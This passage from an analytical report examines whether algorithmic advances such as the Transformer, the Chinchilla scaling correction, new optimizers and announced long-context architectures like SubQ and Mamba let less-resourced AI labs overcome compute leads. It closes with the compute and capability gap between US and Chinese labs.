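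| SGD | AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | Represents word order | 1.44 |
| GeLU | SwiGLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Sets the size of each adjustment over time | Under 1.05 |

Every gain in the table is less than twofold, and the combined gains are smaller than the product of the separate ones. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that used older versions of four components. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. When they also replaced the Transformer with the older LSTM architecture, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

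The likely reason is that developers choose components to work together. The paper compares an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in the original. An ablation therefore tends to exaggerate what each part contributed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because lines fitted through many runs give 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

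If the gains multiplied perfectly, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need seven private improvements of 1.4-fold each to catch up. It would need more if the gains overlapped as they did in this experiment.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. The Transformer instead lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. To compare how the two improve with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. They described the results with the formula

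loss = 1.9 + A × C^−α

where C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The exponent α came out at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the retro Transformer. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 14% of the avoidable loss with an LSTM and about 19% with a Transformer.

That small difference compounds as compute increases. The measured gain of 7.9 applies to very small models. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77.

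The paper reports each gain at the old method's compute level, so a gain of 77 means that a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with a 2017 compute budget while using one seventy-seventh of the compute. On the same curves, a Transformer trained with the whole budget would match an LSTM trained with roughly 300 times as much compute. The formula for effective compute should use this larger number.

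By contrast, the modern and retro Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate (0.093 versus 0.089). The newer components seem to give roughly the same advantage at every size, at least in the range tested.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other change whose value grew with scale corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who called their model Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the error partly to the OpenAI team's use of small models.

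Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's formula for loss to calculate how much compute the mistake wasted. With 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Chinchilla rule gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. A developer following the Chinchilla rule could match the Kaplan model's loss with less than a third of the compute. The compute saving is a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer with little compute would hardly have noticed the mistake, but it rises to about 3.4 at 10²² and over 7 at 10²³.

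The paper reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, with the Chinchilla correction contributing a factor of 3.7. The move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of nearly 1,300, compared with less than three for everything else combined.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

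The largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of thumb. GPT-4 took at least fifty million times as much. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, while keeping the curves fixed to the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930, about twice the current figure.

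The comparison also relies on one kind of LSTM. The researchers tuned it with some care, and a two-layer version did worse. But they found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning how to scale Transformers. A better recipe for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. However, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster than LSTMs on speech, so Transformers probably do gain more from scale, even if the factor of 77 is inaccurate.

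The conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes produced most of the progress is more reliable than any of the totals, because it held in every variation the researchers tried. It may even be too cautious, because they treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. Forethought points to two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, so the size of the gain remains unsettled.

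*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) drew a similar distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances, and tested it on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Method | Expected type | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
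| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods improved with size, as expected. But the supposedly independent gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which looks more like a gain that fades with scale. The experiment used only two sizes and stopped training early, so it can't settle much. The study also reports a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention at the larger size, which is inconsistent with its own definition. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline, so its gain should be at least 1.

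The experiment does show a kind of saving that doesn't appear in FLOP counts. FlashAttention performs essentially the same calculation but moves less data around the chip. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 with almost no change in the number of operations. A developer short of chips benefits from this speedup as much as from a better algorithm.

### Optimizers and weak baselines

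An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Most developers have long used AdamW, and several research teams have announced replacements that they say are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these alternatives against AdamW at four model sizes, from 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

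Wen and colleagues found that many of the claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. They made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model by changing only the learning rate in that recipe. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than well-tuned AdamW.

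When every optimizer was tuned separately, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters and no longer improved scores on practical tests. Fitted curves predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Poor tuning may also partly explain why these gains faded at scale. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and another setting, weight decay, by a fixed rule as the model grew. With that rule, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage vanished with the wrong rule. Some of the first study's researchers then proposed their own fix in *Fantastic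 Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), and reported that it kept Muon 20–30% ahead in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

These gains are hard to measure partly because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly bad setting can hide a real gain or create a false one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon before any of these studies appeared. This shows that the method works at that size, but not how much compute it saved.

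The size of the advantage matters more to an analyst than the disagreement over whether it fades at scale. Even the favorable studies find a factor of only about 1.4, far too small to offset a tenfold compute lead.

### The compute needed to discover a method

A laboratory with few chips can benefit from a private shortcut only if it can find one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop them. The list covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.

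Researchers limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could still have developed about half of the innovations. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at full speed could perform in about 11 hours. The Chinchilla experiments took roughly 2,600 times as much. That was a lot of compute in 2022, but a thousand H100s could now do the work in a few days.

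Some methods need many chips at once even though they need little total computation. Most of these spread a training run across a large cluster and can only be tested properly on one. One of them required hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. That may be too strong, because the estimates count only the experiments that inventors published. A laboratory also needs compute to test ideas that fail and to check in larger runs which successes hold up at scale. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

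Forethought concludes that a limit on the size of training runs would work better than people had thought. This is compatible with Barnett's view, though the two seem opposed, because Barnett considers the compute needed to find a method and Forethought considers the compute needed to benefit from it. For example, eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer but far too few to train GPT-4.

### The odds of beating a tenfold lead

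The experiments support no single rate at which gains hold at frontier scale. Most proposed changes to the Transformer produced no gain to begin with. Among those that did, some gains shrank with scale and others stayed roughly constant, while the gain from the Transformer itself grew. A small laboratory's result at 100 million parameters is therefore weak evidence of how a change will perform at the frontier.

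The condition on the size of the gain is harder to meet. Of the changes these teams tested directly, only replacing the LSTM gave a gain of clearly more than tenfold. Analysts should therefore start out very doubtful of any claim that a new component will cancel a tenfold lead. A claim to have replaced the whole architecture deserves more attention, because the one large gain came from that kind of change.

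Nearly all of this evidence comes from pretraining, but much recent progress has come from later stages, in which models learn to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost much more to run. Forethought suspects that this gain also depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from its successes. Forethought concedes that nobody has measured this well.

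### Who gained from the Transformer

On the fitted curves, developers with more compute gained more from the Transformer. If two developers with a tenfold difference in compute both switched from the LSTM to the retro Transformer, the gap between them would grow from 10 times to about 21 times, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each model.

Google, which had more compute than almost anyone, invented the Transformer and published it in 2017. OpenAI was a much smaller organization, yet it took the lead in language models with GPT-3 in 2020. An analyst who had compared only the two companies' total computing power would not have expected this.

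OpenAI did overtake Google, but the Transformer, which Google also had, did not let it win with less compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it, using more compute than anyone had put into a language model before. Its advantage came from concentrating its resources on one very large run while Google divided a larger total among many projects. Measuring a compute lead therefore requires comparing how much compute each competitor is willing to put into its largest run, as well as how many chips it owns.

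University groups could also use the Transformer for free, but on the same curves, a group with a thousandth of OpenAI's compute gained only about a tenth as much as OpenAI did from using it instead of the LSTM.

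## What became of announced AI architecture breakthroughs

Analysts usually learn of a shortcut from a paper or press release that gives it a new name and claims a large gain, before anyone has run a controlled test. The outcomes of earlier announcements are a better guide than the claimed gain.

This section covers named architectures whose developers claimed, in 2020 or later, that they would match standard or leading models with several times less compute, whether in training, inference or a single operation. It excludes similar methods from Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, because those labs' record as competitors is better judged as a whole. Seven well-known technologies qualify. Most work to some degree, but none has changed who leads at the frontier.

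### Why long texts are expensive

Six of the seven are attempts to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. A Transformer's attention step compares each token with every earlier one to decide which are relevant. A text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, puts the count at 8.6 billion per layer for 128,000 tokens and 549 billion for a million. The rest of the network handles each token separately, so its work grows in proportion to the text's length.

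FlashAttention speeds up this step but still makes every comparison. To make fewer comparisons, developers can replace the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary, or use sparse attention, which compares each token with only a few earlier ones. Finding the right few is difficult because a selection step that scores every pair also needs compute that grows with the square of the length.

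### SubQ

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, launched in May 2026 with $29 million in funding and a model called SubQ, which it said could read 12 million tokens at once. Its sparse attention method chooses which earlier tokens to attend to based on their content. According to the company, the compute needed for both selection and attention grows in proportion to input length, which reduces attention compute nearly 1,000-fold at 12 million tokens.

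"Nearly 1,000" is a generous rounding of about 770. Ramirez and colleagues report that the model attends to 0.13% of token pairs at 12 million tokens, or about one in 770. Their count of operations shows a 64.5-fold saving at a million tokens. A linear method's advantage over a quadratic one grows in proportion to length, so this implies a saving of about 774-fold at 12 million.

At first the evidence for SubQ was a handful of scores the company had published itself. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* quotes an engineer who thought SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer or "AI Theranos", after the fraudulent blood-testing company. Noqta, a technology site, pointed out that 12 million tokens was a research result and that the product offered one million. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that SubQ was an existing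 open model with sparse attention added, and thought the company's speed figures were not obviously consistent with each other.

The technical report, published in June, confirms that Subquadratic started from an open-weight model, as Depue had said, and replaced its attention mechanism. The original was reportedly one of Alibaba's Qwen models, although the report doesn't name it. Subquadratic then trained the converted model on roughly a trillion more tokens. Because another developer had already paid for the original training, SubQ's results are little evidence of what it would cost to build such a model from scratch.

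The June figures are also inconsistent. In the operation count, a dense attention layer needs 252 × 10¹⁵ operations at a million tokens. In the speed test, a dense layer took 54 seconds on an H100. That would require 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than four times what the chip can do. The two measurements must describe different layers or use different ways of counting, though each ratio may still be correct.

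Subquadratic also asked Appen, a company that evaluates AI models, to test SubQ. Appen's tests supported a 56-fold speedup over FlashAttention-2 at a million tokens and a score of 89.7% on a programming test. It is less clear whether Appen verified SubQ's result at 12 million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) lists that result among the benchmarks it says Appen verified, but four days later Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reported that nobody had yet measured that length.

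The 12-million-token test was easy. The model had to find one planted fact in each of 50 texts, and it succeeded in 49. Ramirez and colleagues report a score of 99.12% on RULER, a harder set of 13 tasks that also require combining facts, but only at 128,000 tokens.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the verification. The 56-fold speedup is relative to FlashAttention-2, which dates from 2023. Its successor is 1.5 to 2 times as fast on an H100, which would reduce the speedup to about 28- to 37-fold. Ramirez and colleagues also compare SubQ with the sparse attention in DeepSeek's V3.2 model, and there the saving is 17-fold at a million tokens and 3.2-fold at 128,000. Even these figures overstate SubQ's advantage, because they count DeepSeek's selection step but apparently not SubQ's.

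Established developers have also been reducing the memory that long texts require. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) reports that the memory needed for a million tokens fell from 130 terabytes before 2022 to 890 megabytes in a DeepSeek model released in September 2026. Some of the techniques had failed in 2019 because they hurt quality too much.

On December 2, 2026, Subquadratic released Savant, a model with a window of 4 million tokens. In Dotson's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (2026), chief executive Alex Whedon said that customers needed time to adjust before the company offered 12 million. He added that its business customers usually stop at 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even when their models accept a million. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a 575-fold saving in compute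 per attention layer at 4 million tokens and a 23-fold saving at 128,000. The smaller saving is closer to what those customers would see.

By Subquadratic's own figures, Savant is a good mid-range model. It scored 84.5% on a test of reasoning across documents, just ahead of the 84.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It trailed Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 in software engineering, 66.4% to 71.0%, and Google's Gemini Hydrogen in science, 92.4% to 96.8%. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison were not those companies' flagships. Savant does not lead in general capability, but Subquadratic may well lead in how much text a model can search reliably, since Dotson puts the capacity of the largest frontier models at a million tokens and Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at 4 million.

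### A thousandfold cut in one operation

Suppose attention accounts for a share s of a model's compute and a new method cuts attention k-fold. The whole calculation then becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If a new architecture cuts the compute for a share s of the work by a factor of k, the overall gain cannot exceed a factor of 1/(1 − s), however large k is. If attention is half of the work, even eliminating its compute only halves the total.

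We can estimate attention's share of a model's computation from the model's published dimensions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide. Processing each token takes about 810 billion operations with the parameters and about 2 × 126 × 16,384 × n in attention, where n is the length of the text. Training takes roughly three times as many operations of both kinds, so attention's share stays the same.

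| Length of text | Attention's share of compute | Cut in attention | Gain for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 4% | Attention free | 1.04 |
| 1 million tokens | 84% | 64.5-fold | 5.7 |
| 12 million tokens | 98% | 1,000-fold | 59 |

Meta did most of Llama's training on texts of about 8,000 tokens, where eliminating the compute used for attention would have saved 4% of the total. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would still be almost tenfold behind after that saving. Few texts are as long as 12 million tokens, and even if every training text were, a thousandfold cut in attention compute would reduce total training compute about 59-fold.

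Small experiments exaggerate the benefit of reducing the compute attention uses. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, attention takes about 12% of the compute at the same text length. The rest of the network grows faster than attention as models get larger, so at a fixed text length, more efficient attention saves a smaller share of the total.

The share is higher when models learn to reason or act as agents, because they then produce much longer texts. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that attention that uses less compute speeds up research, because it let them run more than a hundred long-context experiments when most teams could run only a handful. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to training on long texts, and neither implies an overall saving close to a thousandfold.

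### Linear attention, Mamba and the hybrids

Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced linear attention in 2020. It replaces the record of earlier tokens with running totals of fixed size, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. They reported that small image and speech models using it generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times as fast as a standard Transformer.

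Mamba, a state-space model, is the best-known later design of this kind. Like an LSTM, it reads text in order and carries forward a summary. It learns what to keep in that summary and, unlike an LSTM, runs efficiently on modern chips. Albert Gu and Tri Dao announced it in December 2023 and reported that it generated text five times as fast as a Transformer and that a version with about 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size.

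Models like Mamba compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary that loses some detail, so they do worse when they must repeat an exact passage or look up a name in a long list. Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia tested this with 8-billion-parameter models in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). Pure Mamba models matched or beat the Transformer on many tasks but lagged on those that required copying from the prompt. A hybrid with attention in 4 of its 56 layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

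Large developers adopted the hybrid design. Nvidia uses Mamba layers in its Nemotron 3 models, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear use newer forms of linear attention. However, the attention layers that remain limit how much the design can reduce attention compute. If one in eight remains, the reduction cannot exceed eightfold, however long the input is. Academic researchers designed Mamba, but companies with far more compute got most of the benefit.

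Hybrids do not always match full attention at scale. Ramirez and colleagues recount that the Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid in its M1 model and returned to full attention in M2. Its hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests, but at larger scale they fell behind on multi-step reasoning. The supporting software was also less mature. Ramirez and colleagues promote a competing method, but their account draws on MiniMax's own explanation.

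Converting an existing Transformer to linear attention takes less compute than training a linear-attention model from scratch. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen such conversions, some of which had required billions of tokens of training, with a much simpler change. The change let each token in the original models see only the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones, and it required no retraining. This sliding window kept 99.0% of the original models' average score on six standard tests and had the best average in 9 of 11 comparisons.

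Earlier papers had mostly used a window without the first four tokens, a version known to fail badly. Many claims for new optimizers have relied on similarly weak baselines. In the new results, the window's scores for one of the 11 models equal the original's on all six tests, which suggests an error, though leaving that model out barely changes the averages.

The tests behind this result can hardly measure the use of long texts, because a model that sees 64 tokens at a time keeps 99% of its score on them. A startup could truthfully report that its architecture retains 99% of a leading model's performance even though it has lost most of its long-range memory. On RULER, one of the models scored 98.6% with full attention, 22.7% with a window of 512 tokens, and 10.9% with the better of two linear conversions. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues did not test hybrids that retain some full-attention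 layers, so their finding does not count against the designs that large developers use.

### Hierarchical attention

A method from Zyphra, a small AI company, organizes the text as a tree. It summarizes short runs of tokens, then groups of those summaries, and so on upward. To find relevant passages, the model starts at the top and searches only the most promising branches, so the number of comparisons per token grows more slowly than the length of the text.

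In *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026) converted an open 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to subquadratic attention using only a billion tokens of training. With a six-level tree, the converted model scored 93.3% on RULER while reading 1% to 6% of the stored text, compared with 96.0% for full attention. On most other tests the two versions were indistinguishable.

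These measurements stop at 256,000 tokens. The most striking figure, a speedup of roughly 400 times at a billion tokens, was calculated from a model of the hardware. No existing language model can read that much text, and Zyphra has not released an optimized program for the method.

Making the method faster can also reduce its accuracy. At each level, it keeps enough branches to cover a fraction p of the estimated attention, so roughly p^L remains after L levels. The speed forecast uses p = 0.75 and five levels, which leaves about 24%. In one test with p = 0.7 and six levels, which leaves about 12%, the score on competition mathematics fell from 93.1% to 44.0%. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that p would have to change with depth in a carefully chosen way, and that nobody knows whether very long texts would allow this.

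Larger companies are already working on the same idea. Tencent researchers published a version three months earlier in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Zyphra's conversions worked poorly in models with fewer than a billion parameters and much better from about 4 billion upward. If that trend continues, the method will be most useful to developers who can train the largest models.

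### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The startup Sapient Intelligence announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June 2025 as a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module directs a fast one. The model is unrelated to hierarchical attention. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's far larger o3-mini.

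The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found in August 2025 that the model scored 32% on puzzles the developers had not seen and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It then replaced parts of the system to find out what produced the score. An ordinary Transformer of similar size scored within about five percentage points of the original model, so the hierarchy contributed little. Much of the performance came from a loop in which the model repeatedly refined its answer. Most of the rest came from training on the example pairs of the puzzles it would have to solve.

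In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau, who later led the sliding-window study, built the Tiny Recursive Model, which kept the loop but dropped the hierarchy. It had 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. These results are impressive for such small models, but these models solve grid puzzles and cannot hold a conversation or write software. By December 2025, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about 90% on ARC-AGI-1.

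### Seven technologies and their outcomes

Two other designs meet the rule. Hyena, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, replaces attention with long filters. It became the basis of Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA, but not of any leading language model. Microsoft researchers presented RetNet in 2023 as "a successor to Transformer", and no leading developer is known to have adopted it.

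| Announced | Architecture | Claimed gain | Largest test by its developers | Independent check | Use by large labs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Linear attention | Up to 4,000 times faster generation of long sequences | Small image and speech models | Most conversions no better than a sliding window | In hybrids | Absorbed |
| February 2023 | Hyena | 100 times faster than attention at 64,000 tokens | Under 1 billion parameters | Worked in a large DNA model | Not in leading language models | Real but narrow |
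| July 2023 | RetNet | 8.4 times faster text generation at 8,000 tokens | 6.7 billion parameters | None at frontier scale | None known | Unresolved |
| December 2023 | Mamba | 5 times faster text generation | About 3 billion parameters | Nvidia, at 8 billion parameters | In hybrids | Absorbed |
| June 2025 | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Beat o3-mini on puzzles with 27 million parameters | 27 million parameters | Lower score, little benefit from the hierarchy | None known | Real but narrow |
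| May 2026 | SubQ | Nearly 1,000 times less attention compute | 12 million tokens | Appen, in part | None known | Unresolved |
| October 2026 | Zyphra's hierarchical attention | About 400 times faster attention at a billion tokens, by calculation | 35 billion parameters, 256,000 tokens | None | Tencent has its own version | Unresolved |

Of the seven announced breakthroughs, large labs absorbed two, two proved real but narrow, and three are unresolved. None overturned a lead. None was refuted either, but that is probably because few labs try to refute such claims. A convincing test would require training a large model with an unproven design, and a lab that doubts the design would rather use its compute for something else. RetNet counts as unresolved only because nobody has published a frontier-scale test. After more than three years, it would be reasonable to conclude that it failed to displace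 the Transformer.

The list has only seven entries, and they are not fully independent cases, since six address the compute needed for long texts and Mamba is closely related to linear attention. Shortcuts in how models learn from data, or shortcuts from before 2020, could have very different records. An earlier starting date would have added the Transformer, which Google's researchers announced in 2017 with better translations for a fraction of the usual training compute. It is the one architecture with a measured gain of clearly more than tenfold.

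The list probably omits forgotten claims, too. In August 2024 the startup Magic announced a model that could read 100 million tokens, using a method that it said needed about 1,000 times less compute than Llama's attention at that length. The rule excludes this claim because Magic did not say that the model matched leading systems on ordinary tasks. But it closely resembles SubQ's claim, and it had no visible effect on who leads. Adding more such cases would lower the share of announcements that large labs absorb and leave the number of overturned leads at zero.

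The leading labs' private methods are harder to account for. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may already use something like SubQ's attention, in which case a method labeled "unresolved" should be labeled "absorbed". They may also have tried some of these designs at large scale and quietly rejected them.

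## How far Chinese labs have offset their compute deficit

The competition between US and Chinese AI labs is the best current test of whether shortcuts overturn compute leads, because both sides are trying to lead, several groups have estimated the compute gap, and testers regularly run both sides' models on the same benchmarks. Chinese labs have also built many efficiency methods, including mixture-of-experts layers and hybrid attention, into their main products. So far they have remained some months behind the US frontier.

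### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek, a lab owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek's paper on V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million. On January 20, 2025, the lab released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day because investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had ordered.

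DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million was the estimated cost of one training run. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, told Congress that DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time and valued each hour at $2. The total left out the hundreds of experiments that came before. DeepSeek disclosed this in its paper, but many commentators compared the figure with American companies' entire budgets.

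The figure is plausible for what it covered. Epoch AI estimates V3's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at the usual precision, which is normal for a large run.

DeepSeek was also better equipped than the price suggested. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the most advanced AI chips, by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centers.

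V3's technical improvements did save compute, though. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so processing a token takes about an eighteenth of the compute that a dense model of the same size would need. The true gain is smaller, because a dense model that large would probably perform better. V3 also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than higher-precision ones.

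In 2024, DeepSeek introduced another method, multi-head latent attention, which compresses the Transformer's record of earlier tokens. It cut the memory needed for that record by more than 93%. This makes the model much cheaper to run but does little to reduce training compute.

The fairest comparison is probably with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months before V3 and trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 used about an eleventh of that compute and beat Llama on most of the tests for which DeepSeek published results. DeepSeek therefore overcame a tenfold compute disadvantage against one rich American company, but Meta was not the leader, and its next models, released in April 2025, also used mixture-of-experts layers.

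R1 did not take the lead either. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 came out, but did not release o3 until April. The released version of o3 scores 146.8 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, compared with 139.3 for the original R1.

### The gap in compute

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The gap is now about sixfold. How it changes depends on US policy and how quickly Chinese factories can increase AI chip output.

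| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent US chips through American cloud companies | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling, remote access and chip sales | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Rhodium Group considers a muddle between the two policies most likely.

Other estimates of the current gap are close to this one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the United States received 72% of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of roughly seven to one. *Inside the Chinese AI Labs Where America's AI Controls Created Its Toughest Competition* (2026), an essay by Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View, puts the ratio at nearly eight to one at the start of 2026, up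 from three to one in 2023. The essay draws on visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics organizations.

The compute ratio between individual US and Chinese labs is often larger than the ratio between the two countries, because many Chinese companies train their own models and divide the available chips among them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined. The difference is similar for training runs. Epoch AI's rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 times its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3, which was updated two weeks before GPT-5's release.

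Chinese chip production will not close the gap soon. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, a deliberately generous assumption, those chips would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Chips also have to exchange data quickly during training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that Nvidia's links between chips were more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with Huawei's Ascend 910C, though Huawei has since developed a faster link of its own.

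### The gap in capability

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI data that run to December 2025. DeepSeek released V3.2 that month, and it scored 144.6, slightly below the score o3 reached in April.

Estimates from 2026 are much the same. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). In November the writer Dan Wang estimated a gap of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the US frontier to 174 on Epoch AI's index.

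In July, analysts thought Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, could narrow the gap to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). But later that week, British and American government testers published a first assessment of its hacking ability (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Shen reported in a second article that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

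The lag in hacking ability is nevertheless short. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well on three new tests as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

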